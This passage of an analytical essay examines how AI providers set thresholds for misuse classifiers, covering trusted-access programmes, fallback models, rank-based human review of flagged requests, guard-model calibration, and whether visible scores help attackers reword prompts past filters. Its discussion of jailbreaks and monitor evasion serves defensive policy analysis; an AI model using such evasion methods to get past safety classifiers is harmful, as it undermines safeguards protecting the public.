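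Neither company automatically lets an approved customer pass its looser filter on to others. OpenAI forbids customer-facing use of Daybreak. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service. It accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but does not yet accept products that let a deployer's customers type their own prompts. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, business customers can already use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and suggests repairs. A tool like this reduces B by limiting what comes out of the model, so the provider has less need to know who the user is.

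Biology access has opened more slowly. In August 2026 Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme set up with the US government. OpenAI has a programme for organisations whose research purpose matches their institutional mission. Under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must have controls against misuse by their own staff, report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours, and cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over use that broke the terms. The last requirement makes the laboratory pay for more of the harm from a miss, although a small institute could pay for only a tiny part of the damage from an epidemic.

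OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life scientists. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a more strictly monitored Discovery tier for everyday scientific work and a Research tier for the most advanced biology. OpenAI says approved users in its special access programme for life scientists get more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses, but the system still blocks help with turning an organism into a weapon.

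Cloud companies have long made a similar distinction for less dangerous content. Google's Gemini filters are adjustable in some categories and fixed in others. Microsoft has let customers who use OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud adjust the severity at which its filter blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off. These arrangements give deployers a choice in cases where most of the harm falls on their own users.

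### Answer, fall back or block

A fallback model gives the provider three possible actions, so it needs two thresholds. Suppose that B is 10,000 and that blocking a legitimate request causes the user a loss of 1. Sending it to a weaker model causes a loss of 0.2, because the answer is somewhat worse. The weaker model still helps an attacker enough to cause 10% of the harm. The table shows the expected loss from each action for three requests.

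| Probability that the request is harmful | Answer | Fall back | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | **0.10** | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | **0.30** | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 10.00 | **1.20** | **1.00** |

For the first request, answering is cheapest. For the second, answering and blocking are equally bad and falling back costs less than a third as much. For the third, blocking is slightly better than falling back. To find the exact limits, let C be the cost of a block, f the cost of a fallback and r the share of the harm that remains after a fallback. Falling back is the best action when

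f / ((1 − r) × B) < odds that the request is harmful < (C − f) / (r × B)

When misuse is rare, the odds, p / (1 − p), are almost equal to p. With these figures, the lower limit is 0.2 / 9,000, or about 0.002%, and the upper limit is 0.8 / 1,000, or 0.08%. If the provider could only answer or block, it would start blocking at 0.01%. It would therefore use the fallback for some requests it would otherwise have answered and some it would have blocked.

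If a laboratory loses ten times as much as an anonymous user from either a fallback or a block, both of its limits are ten times higher, at about 0.02% for a fallback to the weaker model and 0.8% for a block. A request with a 0.01% chance of being harmful then goes to the weaker model when an anonymous user sends it but gets a full answer when the laboratory does.

Falling back is worthwhile for some requests only if f / C + r is below 1. As fallback models improve, f falls but r rises. If the fallback model allowed 50% of the harm instead of 10%, falling back would be best only when the probability of misuse is between about 0.004% and 0.016%. If it allowed 90%, the sum would be 1.1, and the provider should never fall back.

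*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports Vals AI's test of Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The combined score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers flagged, and 56% when Vals AI counted each flag as a failure. Falling back to Opus 4.8 preserved most of the value on these exam questions, but a weaker model may fall further behind on months of original research.

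Statisticians have long studied the option to withhold a decision. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analyses machines that recognise characters and can reject any they cannot identify with confidence, usually so that a person can look at them. If a mistake carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of t, the machine should reject whenever its best guess has a probability below 1 − t. With a rejection loss of 0.1, it should reject when that probability is below 90%. Chow assumes that the loss from a rejection is the same whatever the character turns out to be. The loss from a fallback is far larger when the request is harmful, which is why the fallback's limits lie so close to zero instead of around 50%.

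### Review by rank

A provider can also set the threshold by how many requests its staff have time to read. Redwood Research suggests that a monitoring system rank requests by how suspicious they are and that experts read perhaps the top 0.1%. Only the order matters, so the scores don't have to be calibrated, and the provider can keep them private. If the experts find an attempt to build a weapon, the provider bans the user and tells the police.

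This can work even with a weak monitor if an attacker needs a lot of help. In Redwood Research's example, an attack requires 100 requests, and the monitor has only a 5% chance of placing each one in the top 0.1%. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the provider catches the attacker 99.4% of the time. But the chance of catching the attacker falls to about 40% if ten answers are enough, and to about 10% if two are. thezvi's objection that an attacker may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge would therefore be serious for this scheme too. Redwood Research doubts that a few answers would help much but recognises that the question may be decisive.

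The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being detected. An attacker who found a disguise that always fooled the monitor could get all 100 requests through. Redwood Research would make this harder by combining several monitors, some of which see only the question or a paraphrase of it, and by banning people caught experimenting. Even with a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker, about one in 200 would succeed. Redwood therefore proposes that the provider close the service or strengthen its checks if more than three police investigations are open at once.

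Reviewing requests takes a lot of labour. If each one takes five minutes, a service with 10 million requests a day needs about 100 full-time reviewers to read the highest-scoring 0.1%. A biology service with 100,000 requests a day needs about one. Redwood Research would put biology in a separate service, charge perhaps five times the normal price so that people use it only when they need it, and require identification.

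If staff read a flagged request only after the user has received an answer, they can't take the answer back. Redwood Research suggests adding a lower cut-off, so that staff read the most suspicious 0.2% of requests and the system refuses the rest of the top 2% or sends them to a weaker model. Staff would also read a few requests chosen at random, which could reveal harmful ones that the monitor ranked too low.

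One weakness of a fixed quota, shared by a cap on the flag rate, is that staff read as much in a quiet week as during a wave of attacks. A quota also exposes many innocent people's questions to staff. If ten requests in a million are harmful and staff read the top-scoring 0.1%, at least 990 of the 1,000 requests they read are legitimate, however good the ranking.

### Reporting error rates to an auditor

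Error rates can show outsiders how strict a filter is without giving an attacker feedback on a particular request. A single overall rate can hide a great deal, though. Suppose that 1% of requests come from biologists and the filter wrongly blocks 3% of those, while it wrongly blocks 0.02% of everyone else's. The overall rate is about 0.05%, which sounds excellent, but biologists face a rate 150 times as high as other people. An auditor would need:

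- the false positive rate for each access tier and type of work, based on flags that people have checked
- both error rates at two or three thresholds near the one in use, which reveal the implied cost ratio
- the detection rate on attacks that the provider did not use to train the classifier
- the written definitions of a harmful and a legitimate request
- a record of any traffic that bypassed the filter, as the contractors' conversations at Anthropic did for eleven months

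Definitions matter because a provider can reduce its false positives by changing its policy. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that users of its programming tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the fall came from its decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, so the classifier itself may have improved by less. A 60% fall could also mean a change from 5% to 2% or from 0.5% to 0.2%, which would affect users very differently.

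An auditor can check false positives fairly easily by reading a sample of flagged requests. Misses are much harder to find. If one unflagged request in a million is harmful, an auditor who reads at random needs to read about three million requests for a 95% chance of finding one. With access to the scores, the auditor can concentrate on requests just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. This is a good reason to show individual scores to an auditor even if the provider keeps them from users.

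The UK AI Security Institute has studied how to use such measurements to decide on release. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises an example of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Testers first attack each safeguard to estimate how much effort it takes to get around. The developer combines these estimates to judge how much the safeguards together would slow an attacker. It then enters this result and tests of how much the AI could help an attacker into a threat model to estimate the remaining risk.

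In an invented example, 200 people a year want help with a weapon, and an unguarded model would raise each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. That is 0.2 extra attacks a year. If tests suggest that the safeguards would make 90% of these people give up, the estimate falls to 0.02, which is below the limit of 0.05 that the developer might have promised. If only half would give up after a new jailbreak appears, the estimate rises to 0.1, and the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. AISI's example includes continuous checks of this kind during deployment, for instance through rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

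A developer could run this calculation separately for each access tier, and an auditor could check every step. The number of would-be attackers is still largely a guess, like B in the expected-cost rule, but the developer has to write the guess down where others can dispute it.

Government testers have already examined one provider's classifier in private. The Record reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier to regain permission to offer Fable 5 after the US government restricted it in June 2026. Anthropic said the classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and endorsed the result. This is better evidence than the company's word alone, but the published figure covers only one known technique and doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the new classifier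 blocks.

### Stolen accounts, exclusion, privacy and the power to decide

Verification identifies the account holder, who may not be the person typing. A small number of stolen accounts could cancel the benefit of verification. Suppose attackers control one in 1,000 verified accounts and 1% of the requests from those accounts are harmful. About one in 100,000 requests from verified accounts is then harmful, the same base rate as among anonymous users in the earlier example, and the looser threshold is no longer justified.

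The cyber programmes therefore require strong account security. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key. Anthropic makes organisations replace their access keys every seven days and will stop accepting them for Defense access from 15 December 2026. Anthropic also requires background checks and company-controlled devices for the higher tiers. The contractors who used an improperly obtained key to reach Mythos Preview in April had access for about two weeks. A seven-day limit would have halved that, unless they could fetch a new key. These measures protect much less against an employee who passes every check and then misuses their access.

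The same requirements exclude some honest people. Individuals can't apply for the higher cyber tiers at either company, however skilled they are. A self-employed tester can't meet Anthropic's requirement for two certified colleagues, although a recognised credential in the firm's name would be accepted instead. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton compares the checks to the rules that make banks identify their customers, and points out that offensive security research can no longer come from an anonymous account. This is a loss for researchers who publish under pseudonyms, though they can still use Anthropic's ordinary models for everyday security work.

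Researchers outside the United States face further barriers. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September 2026, it was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to add foreign partners. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at US universities, so a university in Dhaka would have to seek access under a business agreement. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an applicant's legal environment among the grounds for refusal, because a government might force the organisation to hand over its access. That risk may be real, but an individual scientist cannot reduce it.

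A nationality rule is a poor substitute for verification, because it excludes a vetted foreign virologist and admits an unvetted American. The White House imposed such a rule on 12 June 2026, when it directed that no foreign national, inside or outside the US, should use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everybody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The US government later lifted the restrictions.

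Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. Redwood Research argues that people should not expect their requests to powerful models to be private, much as they don't expect privacy when they email a contractor.

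Anthropic is trying to avoid this choice with a system that runs automated checks on data stored in the customer's own cloud. By default the customer, not Anthropic, does any human review. This protects trade secrets and patient records. But if someone inside the organisation is responsible for the misuse, the first people to see the warning may be the attacker's colleagues or the attacker.

The remaining objection is to the provider's power over access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies help decide which defenders get the best tools, in a field where access to models has become a competitive advantage. OpenAI can suspend an approved biology laboratory at its sole discretion. When choosing Daybreak users, it considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, so a low risk of misuse doesn't guarantee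 approval. An organisation that Anthropic's cyber programme rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

A provider may also have a commercial interest in which users it approves. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has its own laboratory and intends to run early-stage drug programmes in areas that traditional companies find unprofitable. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, but Anthropic could still end up judging whether a rival's research is legitimate enough for its best model. The US government's part in the reviews is a limited check on this, though the June directive showed that the government may apply its own tests.

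Published criteria from outside the industry would make favouritism easier to detect. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is one starting point. If several providers used the same criteria and an independent body heard appeals, a laboratory could challenge a refusal without having to persuade the company that issued it.

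## Whether a score can be read as a probability of harm

The expected-cost rule sets a threshold on the probability of harm, but a filter applies its threshold to a score. A hospital that decides to block requests with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful has to find out which score corresponds to that probability. If it treats the scores as probabilities and blocks every request that scores above 0.0001, it may block a large share of its staff's ordinary questions.

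### Training data and the base rate

Developers need thousands of harmful examples to train a classifier, and ordinary traffic contains very few. They therefore collect attacks, write more or generate them with AI models, and often end up with about as many harmful examples as harmless ones. OpenAI trained its moderation model on a mix of anonymised real data, expert labels and synthetic text. It also used active learning, choosing the examples the model could learn most from. Such a collection is useful for training, but it isn't a random sample of what users send.

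A classifier trained on half harmful and half harmless text learns how likely a text is to be harmful in a world where half of all texts are. Converting its score to a real probability takes one multiplication of odds:

real odds = odds given by the score × (odds of harm in real traffic / odds of harm in the training data)

A score of 0.5 from this classifier means odds of 1 to 1, the same as in its training data, so it is no evidence either way. If one request in 100,000 is harmful in real traffic, a request that scores 0.5 has the same odds of being harmful as any other, 1 to 99,999, which is a probability of 1 in 100,000. The next table shows the same calculation for higher scores and adds the cost ratio at which each score would be the right threshold.

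| Score | Likelihood ratio | Real probability of harm | Cost ratio B/C that makes this score the right threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.009% | 11,000 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | 50% | 1 |

On the logit scale, the correction subtracts about 11.5 from every score, so the order of the requests doesn't change. Harrell recommends this intercept adjustment in *Classification vs. Prediction*. The correction can also raise scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a safety classifier trained on social media posts of which 20% were unsafe. If the share rises to 35%, a post that scores 0.5 has about a 68% probability of being unsafe.

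The formula assumes that only the mix of harmful and legitimate requests has changed, and that each kind looks the same in use as in training. But synthetic attacks used in training, for example, may be blunter than real ones. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two kinds of change in a system that can decline to make a prediction. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, precision fell to 75%. Reweighting the data restored it to 94%, but the system then made predictions for only 46% of requests. When the correct labels for requests changed instead, reweighting could not help, and the developers needed new labels.

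### How well guard models are calibrated

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group a classifier's predictions by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a classifier is 95% confident about each of 100 prompts and classifies 80 of them correctly, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

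*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine open guard models on 12 public datasets of prompts and AI answers. WildGuard did best on prompts, with an average error of 14.4%, and MD-Judge did best on answers, with 11.4%. The worst average on each task was about 28%. Liu and colleagues describe an error above 10% as poor.

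The averages hide large differences between datasets. The first Llama Guard had a calibration error of 9% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI and 68% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. WildGuard's error was 34% on OpenAI's data and 6% on HarmBench. A deployer therefore can't expect one figure for a model to hold for its own traffic. Several models were also overconfident, making most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

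One test suggests that the score for an answer partly reflects the safety of the question rather than of the answer itself. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard a blank answer, which can't help anyone do anything, and asked whether it was safe. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% when the user's question was safe and between 16% and 29% when it was unsafe.

They also tried to correct the scores without retraining. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant to make scores less extreme, reduced WildGuard's average error on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Correcting for the bias a model shows on an empty input reduced the first Llama Guard's error from 28.5% to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%.

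Results for later guard models range from good to very poor:

- *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 4.3% for a guard that gives only a label, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. A guard that reasons before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which leaves almost nothing to adjust.
- In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the best average error was 8.75%. Two of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence.
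- *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes extra training that cut the error of Llama Guard 3 models by 35–40%. It was still between 23% and 29% on one dataset.

A classifier can therefore be well calibrated, at least on test data that resemble the developer's own. But these figures average the error over all scores on benchmarks with plenty of harmful examples, so they are little evidence of whether a classifier can distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk in real traffic.

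A study of prompt injection shows that how well a score works as a probability depends heavily on the proportion of attacks among the inputs. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model trained to give calibrated probabilities for yes-or-no questions, on 47,611 inputs, of which 88% were attacks. Jev's calibration error was 54%. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 64.9% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the legitimate inputs.

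Those rates mean that about 84% of the inputs Jev scored below 0.5 were attacks, so its scores were much too low for this benchmark. If one input in 100,000 were an attack, the same rates would make its scores much too high, because only about 0.007% of the inputs scored 0.5 or higher would be attacks. Lan and colleagues warn against applying their calibration results to ordinary traffic.

Harrell's advice to get more information when a probability is in the middle works only if the classifier's mistakes have middle scores too. In Lan and colleagues' tests, the attacks that Jev missed scored 0.16 on average, and those missed by the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 averaged 0.01 before any correction. Lan and colleagues also tried sending the most uncertain inputs to a stricter reviewer, the language model GPT-5.5. They had to send more than 91% of all inputs to bring the miss rate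 down to 1%, and the combined system then blocked over 40% of the legitimate inputs.

### One threshold on two sets of harmful prompts

A deployer might ignore the probabilities and pick a threshold that performs well in tests, but the result depends on the test prompts. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed Jev in front of a small Qwen language model and varied the threshold. They used 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 prompts from XSTest, which pairs safe questions that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them. The AdvBench count at the higher threshold is calculated from the paper's combined rate for both harmful sets.

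| Prompts | Average Jev score | Result at threshold 0.50 | Result at threshold 0.765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 520 harmful | 0.98 | 2 answered | about 4 answered |
| XSTest, 200 unsafe | 0.87 | 15 answered | 29 answered |
| XSTest, 250 safe | 0.14 | 27 refused | 10 refused |

Raising the threshold prevented 17 wrong refusals. It also let through about two more of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 14 more of the 200 in XSTest. Most AdvBench prompts score so close to 1 that either threshold catches them, while more of the XSTest prompts score between the two thresholds.

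A deployer that tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the higher threshold had almost no downside. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the AdvBench results favour the higher threshold unless stopping one harmful request justifies more than about 1.8 million wrong blocks. With XSTest, the limit is about 97,000. The AdvBench figure is very rough because it rests on only two prompts, but the two test sets clearly give different results, and real attackers' prompts may resemble neither.

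Cognetti and Krishnamachari also chose a threshold on 60% of their prompts, allowing refusals of at most 10% of the safe ones. On the remaining prompts, the threshold refused 14% of the safe ones. That group had only about 100 safe prompts, so the difference could be due to chance, which is a reason to be cautious about tuning on small samples.

Differences between subjects are larger. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's internal activity and was tested on every pairing of 20 domains. A threshold with a 5% false positive rate in one domain typically gave about 7% in another, but in the worst one-twentieth of cases the rate was at least 26–31%. A threshold tuned on general conversations such as WildChat could produce false positive rates this high for virologists.

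### Classifier updates and old thresholds

Retraining can make a deployer's threshold wrong even if the new classifier is just as good. Suppose a deployer considers missing a harmful request 10,000 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, and uses a classifier trained on data that is half harmful. If 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, the right threshold is a likelihood ratio of 10, which corresponds to a score of 0.91. The provider then retrains the classifier on data that is only 10% harmful. The same evidence now scores about 0.53, and a request needs a likelihood ratio of about 90 to reach 0.91. If the deployer keeps its threshold at 0.91, it will act as if a miss were only about 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm, although neither its judgment of those errors nor its traffic has changed.

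*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) found that Perspective API began to give many comments much lower toxicity scores in May 2022, so a comment with any given score was more likely to be toxic than before. A website that kept its old cut-off would have let more abuse through. Measurements that relied on the raw scores showed a sudden fall in toxicity, though commenters had probably not changed their behavior so quickly.

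Changing the underlying model can shift the scale of the scores further. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models that decide when to offer a user help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% ranged from 0.205 for one model to 0.725 for another. One model's F1 score fell by 28 points when it used a threshold meant for a different model.

A provider could convert new scores to the old scale, and OpenAI has promised more consistent scores across future versions. But conversion can't restore the old ranking of requests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studies language models that grade text. In all three model families it covers, two versions agreed less on the ranking than two runs of either version did. Some requests on the safe side of the old threshold will therefore fall on the unsafe side of the new one, and vice versa.

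Deployers may not notice an update. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a provider can redirect a name such as "latest" to a different model without changing the name. The examples in OpenAI's moderation guide use the name "omni-moderation-latest", so a deployer that copies them will receive new versions automatically. A deployer can avoid this by using a dated version for as long as the provider supports it. A deployer that keeps its labelled examples can score them again with the new version and choose a new threshold before switching. If the provider sets the threshold, deployers don't have to do this work, because the provider can retune the threshold before each release.

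### Policy categories and harm

OpenAI describes its moderation scores as the probability that content violates the relevant policies, so even a perfectly calibrated score would not be a probability of harm. For example, viewing the war-film image that scored 0.86 for violence injures nobody, but the score is reasonable because the image does show violence.

Misuse classifiers have the same limitation. Suppose a score correctly gives a 95% probability that a question is about making a virus more dangerous. If one in 1,000 people who ask such questions wants to hurt someone, the probability that the request is malicious is about 0.1%. If only one in 100,000 does, it is about 0.001%. If answering a malicious request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block the question in the first case and answer it in the second. The score is 95% in both cases, so the provider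 can't get the share of malicious askers from the classifier.

Investigators cannot always tell whether a request is harmful, either. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five biology projects. The classifiers blocked requests from two of them, on chikungunya and bird flu, although the bird flu researcher continued on weaker models. The other three went ahead mostly unblocked. In one, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. The classifier let the last two, on venoms and toxins, through by design because it targets information that would help novices make known weapons.

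Anthropic had much more evidence than a score. It knew that the chikungunya work was meant for a military institute, and that one toxin researcher had told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxin vague in progress reports. It still wrote of the scientists involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm". In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. It called most of them ordinary civilian science and said that some could also serve harmful ends, though a CNN report carried by Scripps News described all of them as potentially concerning.

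Asking the scientists might not settle the matter either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. An accident could also release a virus from a laboratory where nobody intends harm.

Doctors can check a cancer model more easily than an AI company can check a misuse classifier. A pathologist can establish from biopsy or surgical tissue whether a tumour was malignant. With enough patients, researchers can see whether 10% of those with a predicted risk of 10% had cancer. An AI company that blocks a request never learns what the requester would have done with the answer, and it rarely learns what people do with the answers it gives. The labels used to test guard models therefore record whether a text fits a policy, which people can judge by reading it.

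Malignancy is also different from harm, so Wynants and colleagues had to estimate the harm separately. But doctors can follow up patients whose cancers they missed. Nobody has comparable records of people who got dangerous answers from an AI model, so whoever sets the threshold has to guess how likely content in the classifier's category is to lead to harm.

### Tuning a threshold on local examples

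Defenders of releasing scores can reply that a deployer doesn't need probabilities. An uncalibrated score can still rank requests for review. A deployer can also label some of its own traffic, measure both error rates at several thresholds and pick the best one. The evidence on ranking is fairly encouraging. Jev had a calibration error of 54%, but it scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen legitimate input 87% of the time. *CorrectGuard* (2026) studies models that estimate whether a safety filter's decision is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best of these models had a calibration error of about 21%, but they still ranked decisions well.

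A classifier that ranks requests well overall can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that matter for rare misuse. In tests by Lan and colleagues, Jev caught only 12.5% of attacks when the false positive rate was held at 1%. In the XSTest experiment, it gave "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?" the same score, 0.88, as a question about ways of executing a person, so no threshold could separate the two.

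Local tuning also needs enough harmful examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites research in which 50 labelled examples recovered most of the calibration lost when the data changed. A random sample of 50 includes about 17 unsafe posts if 35% of posts are unsafe, but almost certainly no harmful requests if one request in 100,000 is harmful.

About 100 harmful examples are a reasonable minimum for measuring a detection rate. If a filter catches 90 of 100, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%, but if it catches 18 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The table shows how long a deployer with 1,000 requests a day would take to receive 100 harmful ones.

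| Share of requests that are harmful | Requests needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 27 years |

A newspaper can therefore tune a filter for abusive comments, but a hospital can't tune one for requests about biological weapons. A provider that gets 10 million requests a day would receive 100 harmful ones at the lowest rate in the table, though it would still have to find those its classifier misses. The hospital could use test attacks from the provider or a public benchmark, but its threshold would then depend on whether those attacks resembled AdvBench, XSTest or neither.

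The hospital can still cap false positives using its own traffic. If it runs ten days' requests through the filter and staff check the flagged ones, a false positive rate of 0.1% will produce about ten wrong flags. But the hospital will not know how many dangerous requests its threshold lets through.

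## Whether disclosed scores help people evade the classifier

A requester who learns that a question scored 0.9 can reword it and see whether the score falls, whereas a patient can't change her tumour by learning its risk score. Many honest requesters would reword the question because their first wording sounded worse than they meant. An attacker can use the score in the same way, which is the main argument for keeping scores secret.

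### What a score adds to a yes or no

A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, and a thief may have to try nearly all of them. But if the lock displays how many dials are right, the thief can turn one dial at a time and open it in fewer than 40 tries.

A misuse score resembles that display. Suppose a filter blocks at 0.7, a request scores 0.95, and three rewritten versions score 0.93, 0.96 and 0.82. A requester who sees only the decisions learns that all three failed, while one who sees the scores also learns that the last change helped most. With language, unlike with the lock, one change can undo another, so a score would save an attacker less work than the display saves the thief.

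Scores also save an attacker more tries against a good classifier than against a poor one, so hiding them protects a good classifier much more. Jev missed about two-thirds of the attacks in tests by Lan and colleagues, so an attacker facing a filter like it usually succeeds within two tries and hardly needs a score. If a filter misses only one wording in 10,000, an attacker who sees only refusals needs about 10,000 tries on average, and a score could save most of them.

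Anthropic reports that testers found one serious weakness in its production system in 198,000 attempts. The system therefore seems hard enough to evade that any help from seeing scores would matter. A provider could measure that help by showing scores to half of its testers and comparing how many attempts each group needs to find a weakness.

Even if a classifier hides its scores, its decision to allow or refuse a request reveals some information. If a bank approved loans on income alone, someone who could apply repeatedly with different figures would need seven applications to find a cut-off anywhere between $0 and $128,000, to within $1,000. A request to an AI model has no single number to adjust, so each refusal reveals less, but someone who keeps trying can still learn something from it.

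### The best threshold once people adapt

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting people, and the other can then spend money or effort to change the features the rule uses. The first player wants to judge people by their original features. In one example, a school notices that successful students have many books at home. If it admits students on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

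The player who publishes the rule can allow for this by making the rule stricter, which in a misuse filter means lowering the threshold. The invented classifier from earlier catches nine of ten harmful requests at a threshold of 0.7. Suppose that attackers who see their scores can reduce them by up to 0.3 before the effort outweighs the benefit. If the threshold stays at 0.7, nearly all of them get through. To keep catching the same nine, the provider has to lower the threshold to 0.4, so disclosure causes about 9,000 more wrong blocks per million requests.

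Honest users can avoid some of those blocks by rewording, but that takes effort as well. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the effort that people who deserve acceptance must put into adapting. It proves, under broad assumptions about that effort, that the most accurate rule is at least as strict when people adapt as when they don't, and that making the rule stricter to gain accuracy always increases the burden. The burden can fall mostly on disadvantaged groups. For example, a virologist who writes in a second language may find it harder to rephrase a question than a native speaker does.

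### What the models assume about the cost of adapting

These results depend on how much of a burden it is for people to change. Hardt and colleagues assume that both players know this burden. Milli and colleagues assume that looking worse is no burden and that looking better is more of a burden the further a person has to go. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) assumes that the burden grows with the square of the effort, so twice the effort is four times the burden. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the decision-maker knows people's motives or original features. That is closer to the position of an AI provider, which sees only the requests people choose to send.

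Rewording a message takes little effort, and another AI model can do it. The bigger drawback for someone evading the classifier is whatever the new wording loses. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews, where a spammer who removes a malware link may escape detection but defeats the purpose of the message.

Anthropic has measured a similar loss. On a test of graduate-level science questions, some jailbreaks reduced the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. Random guessing would score about 25%. An attacker who got past the filter with one of these jailbreaks would receive much worse answers. But the loss varied between jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks attackers can probably find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability. Visible scores would help them, because they could stop changing a request as soon as its score fell below the threshold.

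### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Hiding a rule can also make a classifier less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. They tested this on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. The simulated lender's rule was strict to allow for applicants improving their figures. When applicants could learn the rule only from a few other people's results, the lender's error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than with a published rule. With 4,096 results to learn from, it was still about 4 points higher.

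With few results to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants made errors that lost them a loan they would have got under a published rule. In one simulated case, a woman would have been approved on her true figures, but she changed them because most of her contacts had been refused, and she was refused as well.

The price of opacity can also be negative, which means that secrecy improves the decisions. And the loan results count both kinds of error equally. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, consider each kind of error separately. In their model, one number measures how qualified each person is, and everyone pays the same price to raise it by a given amount. They prove that:

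- revealing nothing lets through no more undeserving people than revealing the whole rule
- revealing the whole rule refuses no more deserving people than any other policy

Keeping a misuse classifier's scores secret tends to stop more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. Suppose that, per million requests, secrecy stops one more harmful request but wrongly blocks 500 more harmless ones, because honest users can't tell how to rephrase them. Secrecy is then better if stopping one harmful request matters more than avoiding 500 wrong blocks.

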